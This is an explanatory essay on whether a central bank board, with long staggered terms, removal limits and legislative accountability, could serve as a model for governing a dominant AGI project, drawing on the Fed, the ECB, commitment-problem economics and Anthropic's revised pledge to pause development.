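# Central bank boards as a model for governing an AGI project

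## What a central bank board is, and why it is proposed as a model for an AGI project

A central bank issues a currency and sets the interest rate that most other interest rates follow. In the United States and the euro area, as in most rich democracies, a board of appointed officials makes these decisions. The politicians who appoint them may not give them orders or dismiss them over a decision they dislike. For example, the President cannot stop the twelve officials in Washington who set the US rate from raising it, even though this can make new mortgages more expensive across the country.

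Some writers on AI have asked whether a board of this kind could govern an AGI project, meaning a public or private organisation that builds AI able to do nearly all cognitive work. The question is most pressing for a project with no close rival.

### The Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve, or Fed, is the central bank of the United States. A seven-member Board of Governors leads it. The President nominates each governor, and the Senate must confirm them. A full term lasts 14 years, and one term expires every second January. According to the Federal Reserve, a President may not remove governors for their policy views.

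The President also picks one of the seven governors as chair, with the Senate's consent, for a four-year term. The Federal Reserve treats the posts of chair and governor as separate, so a chair who steps down can stay on as an ordinary governor. Jerome Powell did this in 2026 when Kevin Warsh succeeded him. Irwin (2026), in *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now*, calls this a break with recent decades, in which former chairs tended to leave the Board early.

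The Board alone regulates banks and makes the rules for the Fed's payment system. It also controls two of the Fed's monetary tools: the discount rate, which the Fed charges banks that borrow from it, and reserve requirements, the share of deposits that banks must hold in reserve. A larger body, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), sets the main interest rate. According to the Federal Reserve's *About the FOMC*, all seven governors and five of the twelve regional Reserve Bank presidents vote on the committee. The president of the New York bank always has a vote, while the other eleven share four one-year voting seats. Presidents without a vote still attend meetings and join the discussion.

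Gigafact's *Does the setting of interest rates depend solely on the Fed Chair?* (2026) explains that the directors of each Reserve Bank appoint its president, subject to the Board of Governors' approval. Five of the twelve votes on interest rates therefore belong to people whom neither the US President nor the Senate picked. Peter Conti-Brown, a legal scholar who studies the Fed, considers this a flaw. He argues that Congress designed the Board to represent the public at the Fed, and that it has lost influence to the Reserve Bank presidents and a series of dominant chairs. The Mercatus Center's *Restoring the Promise of Federal Reserve Governance*, a summary of his study, lists the Reserve Banks' opaque process for choosing presidents among the main faults, and adds that 69 per cent of those presidents are former Fed employees.

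### The European Central Bank

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro. Its main decision-making body, the Governing Council, has had 27 members since Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026. Six form the Executive Board, which runs the bank from day to day. The other 21 are the governors of the national central banks. The leaders of the EU's member states choose the Executive Board, and each country appoints its own governor. All 27 members join the discussion, but only 21 vote at any one meeting, because the national governors share 15 votes in rotation.

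The Council decides on interest rates every six weeks and also helps supervise banks. As the ECB's *Governing Council* describes the procedure, a separate Supervisory Board drafts each supervisory decision, and the Council adopts the draft unless it objects. The Council holds separate meetings on supervision to keep it apart from interest-rate decisions.

On 29 October 2026 the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB) left its deposit rate, the interest banks earn on money they hold overnight at the ECB, at 2.50 per cent. Hours earlier, the ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, had announced that she would leave in February 2027, about nine months before her term was due to end.

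### How an interest rate decision reaches the economy

A central bank is the only issuer of its currency, so it can set the price at which banks obtain it. The Fed targets the federal funds rate, the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. When the FOMC raises its target range for that rate, the Fed pays banks more interest on the balances they hold with it. Banks have little reason to lend to each other for less than they can earn at the Fed, so the overnight rate rises too.

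When a central bank raises its interest rate, banks charge more for mortgages and business loans and pay more on savings. A family might put off buying a house, and a firm might put off building a warehouse. Share and property prices tend to fall, so their owners feel poorer and have less collateral to borrow against. The currency tends to strengthen, which makes imports cheaper. Spending falls relative to what the economy can produce, so sellers are less able to raise prices.

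Part of the effect comes through expectations. Long-term interest rates depend on where investors think short-term rates will go, so a hint about next year's policy can change mortgage rates today. Firms that trust the central bank to keep inflation low also have no need to raise prices in advance.

The ECB's *Transmission mechanism of monetary policy* describes the lags between a change in interest rates and its effect on inflation as "long, variable and uncertain". A rate rise soon starts to hurt borrowers, but the lower inflation may arrive only after the next election. A politician in charge of the interest rate would have good reason to cut it before an election and leave the resulting inflation to a successor.

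### Insulation, independence and accountability

*Insulation* is the legal and practical protection of a board from those who would benefit from steering its decisions. The Fed's insulation includes long terms and limits on removal. According to Federal Reserve History's *The Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System*, the Board also gets no funding through the congressional budget, so Congress cannot punish an unwelcome decision by cutting its funding the next year. Custom also protects a board, and it binds the board's members as much as the politicians. In the Cyprus Mail's *ECB holds interest rates steady as energy shock threatens inflation and growth* (2026), a source said that Lagarde was leaving early so that she could speak on political matters, which people expected her to avoid while she led the ECB.

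The Fed's insulation from politics came under heavy strain in 2026. President Trump wanted lower interest rates and tried to dismiss a governor, Lisa Cook, for alleged mortgage fraud, which she denies. The courts have so far kept her in office. In September the FOMC raised the rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to a range of 3.75 to 4 per cent. At its next meeting, less than a week before the midterm elections, it left the rate unchanged. Mint's *Fed holds rates, says more data will help next decision* reports that two members, including Cook, dissented because they wanted a further rise.

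Central bank independence comes in two kinds. *Instrument independence* is freedom to choose how to reach a goal that someone else has set, and *goal independence* is freedom to choose the goal itself. Congress has given the Fed two goals, maximum employment and stable prices, and lets the FOMC decide what interest rate would best achieve them. The Federal Reserve's *How We Conduct Monetary Policy* uses the term "operational independence" for this. A central bank with full goal independence could decide to target the exchange rate instead of employment, which the Fed may not do. But the Fed has some goal independence, because Congress never put a number on "stable prices" and the FOMC itself chose to aim for 2 per cent inflation.

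The political scientist Mark Bovens defined *accountability* narrowly, as a relation between someone who acts and a forum that judges the action. A board is accountable in this sense if its conduct is visible, it must justify itself to a forum, and the forum can impose consequences.

The FOMC makes its conduct visible by publishing a statement after each rate decision. The October 2026 statement, reprinted in Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026), gives the vote, 10 to 2, in its opening line. But the board partly controls how much the public sees. Warsh has shortened the press conferences, and Mint's *The Fed's plan for fewer policy meetings could bring more market whiplash* reports that meetings with a rate decision and a statement will fall from eight a year to seven in 2027 and six in 2028.

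The Fed justifies its decisions mainly to Congress, where the chair testifies before committees twice a year. Powell said in January 2026 that "our window into democratic accountability is Congress", and Mint's *The midterms give Fed more room to raise rates* recalls this as advice to his successor.

Congress has few ways to respond when the Fed's board has simply made a bad decision, and they are blunt. It can rewrite the law that gives the Fed its goals and powers, or the Senate can refuse to confirm a chair for another term. Warsh's term as chair ends in May 2030, and by then he may need the votes of Democrats, nearly all of whom opposed him in 2026. The Senate has no such leverage over a governor who has served a full 14-year term, because that governor cannot be reappointed.

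### The problem of an AGI board

If one AGI project gets so far ahead that nobody else can match its systems, someone will have to decide when a system is safe enough to release, who may use it and for what, and whether to halt training when tests go badly. The project's owners would profit from an early release, its executives would gain from making these decisions themselves, and a head of government might want the system for war, surveillance or staying in office. All of them would have a motive to steer the project's board, and some would probably appoint or pay its members.

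OpenAI's history illustrates how strong that pull can be. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been candid with the directors. Within days Altman was back and the board was out, as Caputo (2024) recounts in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*. The directors had the formal power to dismiss him but could not enforce their decision.

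The board needs protection from owners, executives, government and anyone else with a motive to steer it, but someone must still be able to correct it. If nobody, including the public, could remove its members, overrule them or cut off its funding, the members would hold the power that the designers wanted to keep from any single group. In most industries, competition limits the harm a bad board can do, because customers and staff can leave for another firm. A project without a close rival faces much less of that pressure, so the limits have to come from the board's design and the law around it.

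Central banks attract attention because they appear to have solved a version of this problem. They are expert bodies with large specialist staffs, and they are slow to capture. In November 2026, well into his second term, Trump had a chair of his own choosing but was still one seat short of a majority on the Federal Reserve Board. Stephen Miran, a White House adviser he had put on the Board in 2025, dissented in favour of easier policy at all six meetings he attended. Another official joined him only once, according to Hindustan Times' *The Democratic surge will cap Trump's reach at the Fed*. Central banks also still answer to a legislature. In *The institutional form of independent central banks* (2026), Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, describes independence as "insulation from short-term political pressures within a democratic framework". He argues that Parliament wrote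 his bank's objectives and can change them.

Bailey, who is defending his own institution, acknowledges that some critics think central banks serve the financial markets and others think they are too remote from what citizens want. He concedes that criticism from opposite sides does not prove a central bank right. Both complaints would also apply to an AGI board. Most people with the necessary expertise work or have worked in the AI industry, so they could be suspected of governing in its favour, and few voters could follow the technical reasons for their decisions.

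The Fed is also hard to copy because much of its protection comes from other institutions. Judges kept Cook in her post. The Senate decides who may join the Board, and Irwin expects the Democratic majority elected in November 2026 to block any nominee it considers too close to the White House. A company could write seven seats and 14-year terms into its charter, but it would have no Senate to vet the nominees, and owners can usually get enough votes to amend a charter.

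Caputo applies the central bank analogy to safety teams inside AI companies. He would protect these teams from dismissal and fund them with money that does not depend on the company's growth. Others have applied the analogy to a government-run project, where the head of government may have the strongest motive to interfere.

Caputo also grants that such protections slow decisions down and use up effort that could have gone into the benefits of AI. In a government-run project, each layer of insulation would also make it harder for voters to correct a mistaken board. A central bank board combines many separate devices, including long terms, limits on removal, voting rules, a goal set by law and a duty to explain. Which of these would still work in an AGI project, and what drawbacks would they have?

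## Why a government would give up control: the commitment problem

The standard economic case for an independent central bank is that even an honest and far-sighted government would produce too much inflation if it controlled the interest rate, and could do better by handing control to someone else. Elections also give politicians a reason to misuse the interest rate, but this argument does not depend on them.

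The argument rests on a *commitment problem*, which arises when it is best to make a promise in advance but tempting to break it later. Economists also call this time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate it with houses on a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build there, so it might announce that it will never pay for flood defences. But once the houses exist, protecting them is worth the cost. Builders foresee this and ignore the announcement, and the government ends up paying for dams and levees. A law against building on the plain would have avoided the expense.

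Patents raise the same problem. Once a firm has invented a drug, the public would gain most if every other firm could copy it. But if a government allowed this, firms would soon develop fewer new drugs, so legislators fix the length of a patent in advance and do not change it afterward.

### How the temptation produces inflation

Kydland and Prescott applied this reasoning to inflation and unemployment, and Robert Barro and David Gordon developed it further. Economists now often teach a version that uses output instead of unemployment.

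Firms and workers agree on wages for the coming year according to the inflation they expect. The policymaker then chooses actual inflation. If prices rise faster than people expected, wages lag behind, labour becomes cheap and firms produce more:

y − y* = b(π − πᵉ)

Here y is output and y* is its normal level, which the economy produces when inflation matches expectations. Inflation is π, expected inflation is πᵉ, and b measures how strongly output responds to unexpected inflation.

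The policymaker wants to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = ½π² + ½λ(y − y* − k)²

The first term is the loss from inflation. The second is the loss from missing an output target set k above the normal level, and λ is the weight the policymaker gives to output. A sensible policymaker might want more than normal output because taxes and monopolies hold the normal level below the best level for society.

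By the time the policymaker acts, people have already signed their wage contracts, so πᵉ is fixed. The inflation rate with the smallest loss is then:

π = λb(k + bπᵉ) / (1 + λb²)

If λ = 1, b = 1 and k = 3, the formula becomes π = (3 + πᵉ)/2. If the public expects no inflation, the policymaker chooses 1.5 per cent and output rises 1.5 per cent above normal. But people who understand the policymaker's position will not expect zero. If they expect 1.5 per cent, the policymaker chooses 2.25 per cent, and if they expect 2.25 per cent, the policymaker chooses a higher rate still. The policymaker delivers exactly what the public expects only when the public expects 3 per cent. For any values of λ, b and k, inflation settles at λbk.

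At that point everyone expects the inflation, so output is back at its normal level and the country has 3 per cent inflation without having gained anything from it.

| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output compared with normal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5 |
| 0% | 1.5% | +1.5% | 2.25 |
| 3% | 3% | 0% | 9 |
| 3% | 0% | −3% | 18 |

If the public believes a promise of zero inflation, breaking the promise halves the loss, from 4.5 to 2.25. Once the public expects 3 per cent, suddenly cutting inflation to zero would cause a recession and double the loss, from 9 to 18. So inflation stays at 3 per cent, although everyone would be better off if the policymaker could credibly promise zero inflation.

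Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem arises even though their policymaker takes the whole future into account at every step. It occurs because nobody can make next year's policymaker consider how next year's choices affect what people expect today.

A good reputation can partly substitute for a binding rule. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, study a policymaker who deals with the same public year after year and so loses trust by breaking a promise. Inflation then falls between zero and the full λbk. It is closer to λbk when the policymaker cares little about the future, as a government that expects to lose the next election might.

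Alan Blinder, vice-chair of the Federal Reserve in the 1990s, thought the model misdescribed central bankers like him. In *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998), he argued that they do not try to push output above its normal level. In the model's terms, their k is zero and the extra inflation disappears. If he is right, a government can still gain from delegation, because it can appoint people who do not share its ambitions for output.

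### Two ways to design the board

Kenneth Rogoff showed in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) that society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example above, a board that gave output a weight of one third instead of 1 would cut inflation from 3 per cent to 1 per cent.

A board that is stricter on inflation than the public is worse at softening economic shocks. Suppose oil prices jump after workers have signed their contracts, and output would fall by 2 per cent if the central bank kept inflation where people expected it. A board with society's own preferences would let inflation rise by one percentage point, and output would fall by only 1 per cent. Rogoff's stricter board would let inflation rise by only half a point, so output would fall by 1.5 per cent. A board that cared only about inflation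 would allow the full 2 per cent fall. Rogoff therefore recommended appointing someone who is stricter on inflation than the public but still gives some weight to output.

In *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (1995), Carl Walsh suggested a way to avoid this drawback, at least in theory. The government would keep a central banker with ordinary preferences and add a penalty proportional to inflation. In the example, the central banker would have to lose 3 units, in pay or in some other form, for each percentage point of inflation. This exactly cancels the temptation to surprise the public with inflation. Average inflation falls to zero, and the central banker still responds to an oil shock as society would wish.

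New Zealand came close to this idea with a 1989 law that let the government dismiss the central bank's governor for missing an agreed inflation target. Inflation rose above the target in the mid-1990s, but the governor, Don Brash, kept his job.

Bennett McCallum's more basic objection to Walsh's contract, in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995), was that the government has to enforce it. A government that wants a burst of growth before an election has no reason to punish the central banker who provides one, so the contract moves the commitment problem from the central bank to the government. A contract or a law helps only if breaking or changing it is harder than changing an interest rate.

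### Do independent central banks have lower inflation?

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers published the best-known comparison, *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, in 1993. They compared average inflation in 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988 with a score for central bank independence, the average of two earlier indices. Germany and Switzerland had the top score of 4, and their inflation averaged about 3 per cent a year. New Zealand, with the lowest score of 1, averaged 7.6 per cent, and Spain, with 1.5, averaged 8.5 per cent. Countries with independent central banks did not have slower growth or higher unemployment. This fits the theory that a credible central bank removes inflation that was not raising output.

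But 16 countries is a small sample, and a central bank can have less independence in practice than it has by law. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti addressed both problems in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992). They scored the laws of up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989 on 16 points, including how long the governor serves, who can dismiss the governor, what goal the law sets and how much the bank may lend to the government. More legal independence went with lower inflation in rich countries, but they found no such link in developing countries.

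Researchers have also counted how often countries replaced their central bank governors. Argentina had a new one almost every year. Developing countries that replaced governors more frequently tended to have higher inflation, which suggests that a government can defeat a protective law by removing the people it protects. But it is uncertain which causes which, because high inflation can also lead a government to replace its governor.

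Newer indices track central bank laws year by year, so researchers can study what happens when a country changes its law. Davide Romelli's index, introduced in *The Political Economy of Reforms in Central Bank Design* (2022), scores 42 features of these laws. He later extended it to cover 155 countries from 1923 to 2023, and found that governments had resumed strengthening independence after a slowdown that followed the 2008 financial crisis. In *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020), Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez used another year-by-year index to study inflation in 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013. They report that greater legal independence went with lower inflation in these countries too, contrary to the earlier result.

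Adam Posen, who later sat on the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, doubted that independence caused low inflation. In *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995), he argued that a country gets both an independent central bank and low inflation when powerful groups in it oppose inflation. He chiefly meant the financial sector, but a whole public can oppose inflation too, as in Germany, where hyperinflation wiped out savings in 1923. When Posen added a measure of the financial sector's political strength to the comparison, legal independence no longer helped predict inflation.

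Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron reached a similar result using a different method in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (1997). They compared about 60 countries and found that central bank independence explained very little of the difference in inflation once they accounted for other factors, such as openness to trade, political stability and past inflation.

One reply to Posen comes from Britain, where a new government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in May 1997, days after winning an election. The British public cannot have become more hostile to inflation overnight. Yet Mark Spiegel, in *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Expectations* (1998), compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones and found that investors expected less inflation after the announcement. This evidence comes from only one country, and it shows a change in investors'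 expectations rather than in inflation itself.

*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and colleagues, offers an explanation for the conflicting results. It found that making a central bank independent reduced inflation most in countries with moderate checks on politicians, a pattern that averaging across all countries hides. Politicians who faced weak checks could ignore the new law, while countries with strong checks already had fairly good policy.

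The evidence for the theory's mechanism is weaker. If the public trusts an independent central bank, the bank should be able to bring inflation down with less unemployment than a bank under political control. In *Central Bank Independence and Disinflationary Credibility* (1998), Posen looked for this advantage in rich countries and did not find it. Independence may therefore reduce inflation mainly because independent officials are willing to accept the unemployment that lower inflation requires, and politicians are not.

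### A promise to halt AI development

A promise to stop at a danger threshold seems to pose the same kind of problem. While the threshold is years away, an AI company gives up almost nothing by making the promise, which may attract cautious researchers and reassure the public. Once the company reaches the threshold, stopping means giving up revenue and perhaps its lead, and it has already received the benefits of the promise.

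Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, made a promise of this kind in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out safeguards for each level of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original statement that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind.

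Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company kept its existing safeguards. But it turned many of the stricter requirements for future models into recommendations for the whole industry, and no longer promised to follow them alone.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change mainly by the behaviour of the company's rivals. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

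Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. The company's tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. The political climate had also turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards, such as security that could stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model.

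Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the required protections ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down by about as much. He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the dangerous capabilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable judgements.

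If a company does its own testing, any large penalty of the kind Walsh proposed gives it a strong reason to conclude that it has not crossed the threshold that triggers it. A central banker has less room to reach a convenient conclusion, because a separate statistical agency usually measures inflation.

People disagree about how binding the pledge ever was. Karnofsky says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had included an escape clause. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival close to causing a catastrophe, while the second version also covered any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. A critic in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replies that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy to him as binding, and that a promise the company can change at any time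 is not a commitment.

The economic theory supports the critic on this point. In *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981), a government has discretion when it gives no guarantees about its future behaviour. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps govern the company, so the people who made the promise could release themselves from it.

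### Why rivals change the argument

Anthropic abandoned its promise, but that does not show that it faced the same problem as a central bank. In the inflation model, the temptation comes from the public's trust, because the policymaker gains by creating more inflation than people planned for. A kept promise pays off even if no other country cooperates. For example, Switzerland averaged about 3 per cent inflation in Alesina and Summers's data while neighbouring Italy averaged more than 7 per cent.

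An AI company gains from breaking its pledge mainly because its rivals are still advancing. If it leads by three months and pauses for six, a rival reaches the same capability first, possibly with worse safeguards, and the pause may have made the world no safer. If Anthropic is right about this, dropping the pledge was a reasonable response to other companies' behaviour, and a board fully protected from investors might have made the same decision. A stricter board of the kind Rogoff recommended would pause more readily, but it could not make rivals pause.

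Trust still matters to some extent. Another critic in the comments says that people made career decisions because of the pledge, much as inventors invest because they expect a patent. Karnofsky answers that he has seen few concrete examples. A believable promise by Anthropic to slow down could also lead some rivals to do the same. Karnofsky thinks this unlikely, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

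Williams and Freund accept that rivals are a real problem, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep. But they think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They add that if rivals are the obstacle, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds everyone.

Anthropic has since slowed down, though no pledge required it to. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that six weeks is a substantial delay when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.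 Anthropic had gone public only days earlier, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its shares jumped on the news.

So investors do not always punish caution, and a company can pause because its leaders think it wise. But the company chose this delay itself and expected it to be short. Stopping for years at a threshold would be much harder. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation to govern the pace of AI development rather than relying on voluntary restraint.

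The case for borrowing from central banks is stronger for an AGI project with no close rival than for a company in a close race. A dominant project could not easily use competition as an excuse for breaking a promise to halt. The remaining temptations to break it would come from its owners, executives and government, and an insulated board is supposed to protect the decision from them.

Anthropic's policy makes the same distinction. An appendix to version 3.0 still commits the company to delay if it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It must also delay if all the relevant competitors can show strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs.

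Anthropic's commitment to delay while it is in the lead ends when the company no longer believes that its lead is significant. A long delay would shrink the lead, and Anthropic's executives and investors would then have a strong incentive to conclude that rivals were close behind. A board could guard against this only if someone outside the project's control measured the lead, and if the people who wanted to resume development could not replace the board or rewrite its rules.

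## Long and staggered terms

A board cannot hold an AGI project to a promise if the people who want to break it can quickly replace the members. The Fed and the ECB guard against this with long terms. The Fed also has *staggered terms*, which end on different dates so that no one can replace the whole board at once.

### The rules

The Fed's seven governors serve 14-year terms, one of which ends on 31 January of every even-numbered year. According to the Federal Reserve, a term ends on its fixed date regardless of when the governor took the oath, so someone who arrives late serves for less time. Jerome Powell joined the Board in May 2012 to finish a term that Frederic Mishkin had left in 2008. That term ended in January 2014, and Powell then received a full term, which runs until January 2028.

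Under the law published on the Federal Reserve's website, a governor who has served a full 14-year term cannot be reappointed to the Board. Governors whose terms have ended stay in office until a successor is ready. The President and Senate can renew the chair's separate four-year term. Congress lengthened governors' terms from 10 years to 12 in 1933 and to 14 in 1935, according to GovInfo, the government's legal database.

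The European Union's *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (2016) gives each of the six members of the ECB's Executive Board a non-renewable eight-year term. Governors of national central banks must get terms of at least five years, and the statute does not forbid reappointing them. It also does not require the Executive Board's terms to end on different dates. If a board member leaves early, the successor gets a full eight-year term, whereas at the Fed the successor only finishes the old term.

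Long terms let members outlast the politicians who chose them. A US president can win only two four-year terms, so a governor who serves all 14 years will work under at least one other president. Staggered terms prevent the winner of a single election from replacing the whole board, and they keep some experienced members in place. The ban on a second term means members don't have to please politicians to be reappointed. The Fed's chair lacks this last protection. Janet Yellen, for example, led the Fed for only four years because Trump chose Powell to replace her.

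### How long a president needs to gain a majority

Suppose a new president takes office in January 2029 and no governor leaves early. Terms end in January of 2030, 2032, 2034 and 2036, so the president fills a fourth seat, and gains a majority of the Board, after about seven years. The president must win a second election to reach that point, and then has only one year left in office. A president who serves a single term fills two seats.

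Four governors can outvote the other three on bank regulation, but they have only four of the FOMC's twelve votes on interest rates. A U.S. president who relied on governors alone would need all seven for a majority, which would take 13 years. The president might get a majority sooner through the Reserve Bank presidents, because the Board approves their selection and can replace them. Brookings' *Who has to leave the Federal Reserve next?* cites a 2019 Justice Department opinion that the Board may dismiss them at will, but no court has tested that opinion.

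Presidents fill seats much faster than scheduled because governors resign. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Board* (2026) lists every appointment since 1936. Jimmy Carter appointed six governors in his four years. Gerald Ford appointed five in less than two and a half years, though only one term was due to end in that time.

Joe Biden had filled three seats after 18 months in office and a fourth after 32. The appointment histories in *Federal Reserve Board* (Leubsdorf, 2025), an earlier edition of the same survey, show that only one of those four seats, Philip Jefferson's, had opened on schedule.

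### Why governors leave early

Governors who have left the Board since 1936 served 6.8 years on average, and half of them served 5.2 years or less. Some had short terms because they were finishing someone else's. Others took better-paid work or retired.

The law gives governors a small reason to complete their terms. Those who leave early must wait two years before working for a bank that belongs to the Federal Reserve System, but those who serve in full may do so immediately.

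Resignations also leave seats empty while the President looks for a nominee and the Senate decides whether to confirm them. Based on dates from the Congressional Research Service, the Board had all seven governors for only about 40 per cent of the period between August 1979 and May 2026. It had three governors for several months in 2018.

Some critics think governors are too secure. In *Reform the Federal Reserve's Governance to Deliver Better Monetary Outcomes*, Katz and Miran (2024) blame the Fed's governance, including its long terms, for groupthink and for the high inflation after the pandemic. They complain that Fed officials can lose their jobs over improper personal trading but not over a ruinous policy mistake.

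Katz and Miran would shorten Federal Reserve governors' terms and let the President dismiss them. To stop the President from dominating interest-rate decisions, they would give all twelve Reserve Bank presidents a permanent vote and let state governors choose the directors who appoint those bank presidents. Their proposal therefore protects interest-rate decisions by dividing the power of appointment instead of limiting how quickly the President can use it.

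Their complaint about accountability is serious, but long service is a weak explanation for groupthink because half of all governors leave within about five years. Stephen Miran, the second author, joined the Board in 2025.

### The test in 2026

Adriana Kugler resigned in August 2025, and Trump appointed Miran to the rest of her term, which ended in January 2026. Miran stayed on after that until Kevin Warsh took the seat in May. Warsh had to become a governor to become chair, and Miran's was the only seat available.

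Trump got a new chair, but his appointees still held three of the Board's seven seats. If Powell had left the Board when his time as chair ended, as his recent predecessors did, Trump could have nominated a fourth governor while Republicans still controlled the Senate.

Powell stayed at the Fed as a governor after his time as chair. According to the Associated Press' *Unorthodox leadership change at the Fed* (2026), he had long planned to retire but changed his mind because of the administration's legal attacks on the Fed, including a criminal investigation involving him. Semafor's *Powell vows to stay at Fed as a governor* (2026) reports that he promised Warsh he would keep a low profile. The last former chair to remain for more than a few weeks was Marriner Eccles, who stayed from 1948 to 1951.

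Powell's is the only term that ends before Trump leaves office in January 2029. By staying until it ends in January 2028, Powell can keep a fourth seat from Trump for about 20 months, or longer if the Senate has not confirmed a successor by then. Trump could gain a seat sooner by removing Lisa Cook, who has refused to attend a White House hearing on her dismissal (Los Angeles Times, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026).

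Much of the Board's protection therefore depends on whether its members choose to stay. In *Fed Board Members*, the journalist Josh Barro argued in May that they had a civic duty not to resign, even at considerable personal sacrifice. The law cannot impose that duty, and a governor may fall ill or want another job.

Irwin suggests that Powell, Jefferson and Michael Barr may feel freer to leave if they trust the new Senate to block unsuitable successors. But if two of the three resigned and the Senate blocked their replacements, Trump's three appointees would be a majority of the remaining five members.

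However, a president who has appointed a majority of the board does not necessarily control it. *Fed-Zinserhöhung* (2026), a German preview of the Fed's December meeting, reports that Christopher Waller, whom Trump appointed in 2020, wants the Fed to consider raising rates by half a percentage point, although Trump has been demanding lower rates. Counting seats shows how soon a president could gain control in the worst case, where every appointee obeys.

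Christine Lagarde's departure from the ECB is the opposite of Powell's decision. In February 2026, a person familiar with her thinking told the Financial Times that she wanted Emmanuel Macron and the German chancellor to help choose her successor before France's presidential election in April 2027 (also published in The Irish Times as *Christine Lagarde to leave ECB before the end of her eight-year term*, 2026). If Marine Le Pen's party wins that election, it will have had no say in choosing the new ECB president, who will serve until 2035.

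ETV Bharat's *European Central Bank President Christine Lagarde Will Resign February 7* (2026) adds that Isabel Schnabel will leave the Executive Board in January and Philip Lane in May. EU leaders will therefore fill three of the board's six seats within five months, probably as a package. Without a rule that staggers terms, one group of politicians can choose much of the board at once.

Powell and Lagarde both affected which politicians could choose their successors. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Powell's decision "a violation of all Federal Reserve norms", and Le Pen's voters could object to Lagarde's for a similar reason. Even if both acted to protect their institutions, unelected officials should not routinely decide which elected politicians get to make appointments.

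An AGI project's charter could reduce this problem by copying the Fed's rule that a replacement serves only the rest of the departing member's term. It could also let a separate body fill any seat vacated early, so that a well-timed or pressured resignation would not give the usual appointer an extra seat to fill.

### Terms for an AGI board

A 14-year term is very long given how fast AI changes. When Powell joined the Fed in May 2012, deep learning had not yet become the main approach to AI, and ChatGPT was ten years away. A board member chosen then for technical knowledge would have had to relearn most of the field while in office. In early 2026, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching their next danger thresholds within two years, the same as the gap between consecutive appointments at the Fed.

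Faster rotation would bring in newer expertise, but it would also let an owner or a head of government take over the board sooner. The table compares two seven-member boards, each with a single appointer. One replaces a member every two years, which is the Fed's formal schedule, and the other replaces one every six months.

| | One new member every two years | One new member every six months |
|---|---|---|
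| Length of term | 14 years | 3.5 years |
| Time for a new appointer to fill four seats | 6 to 8 years | 18 to 24 months |
| The same, if two members resign early | 2 to 4 years | 6 to 12 months |
| Average time since members joined | 7 years | 21 months |

The ranges depend on how soon a term ends after the new appointer takes control. The third row assumes that the two members resign at once and that neither one's term was about to end.

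On the slower board, the average member joined seven years ago, before most of the systems under discussion existed. The faster board is much more up to date, but a US president could control it halfway through a first term. A compromise would be to appoint one member a year to a seven-year term, so that a president would need three to four years to gain control.

Which board is safer depends partly on how quickly AI develops, which nobody can be sure of when writing the charter. If the project faces its most dangerous decisions within a year or so, the faster board would probably still have a majority that the new appointer did not choose. If those decisions are spread over a decade, an appointer who stays in power could replace every member of the faster board more than twice.

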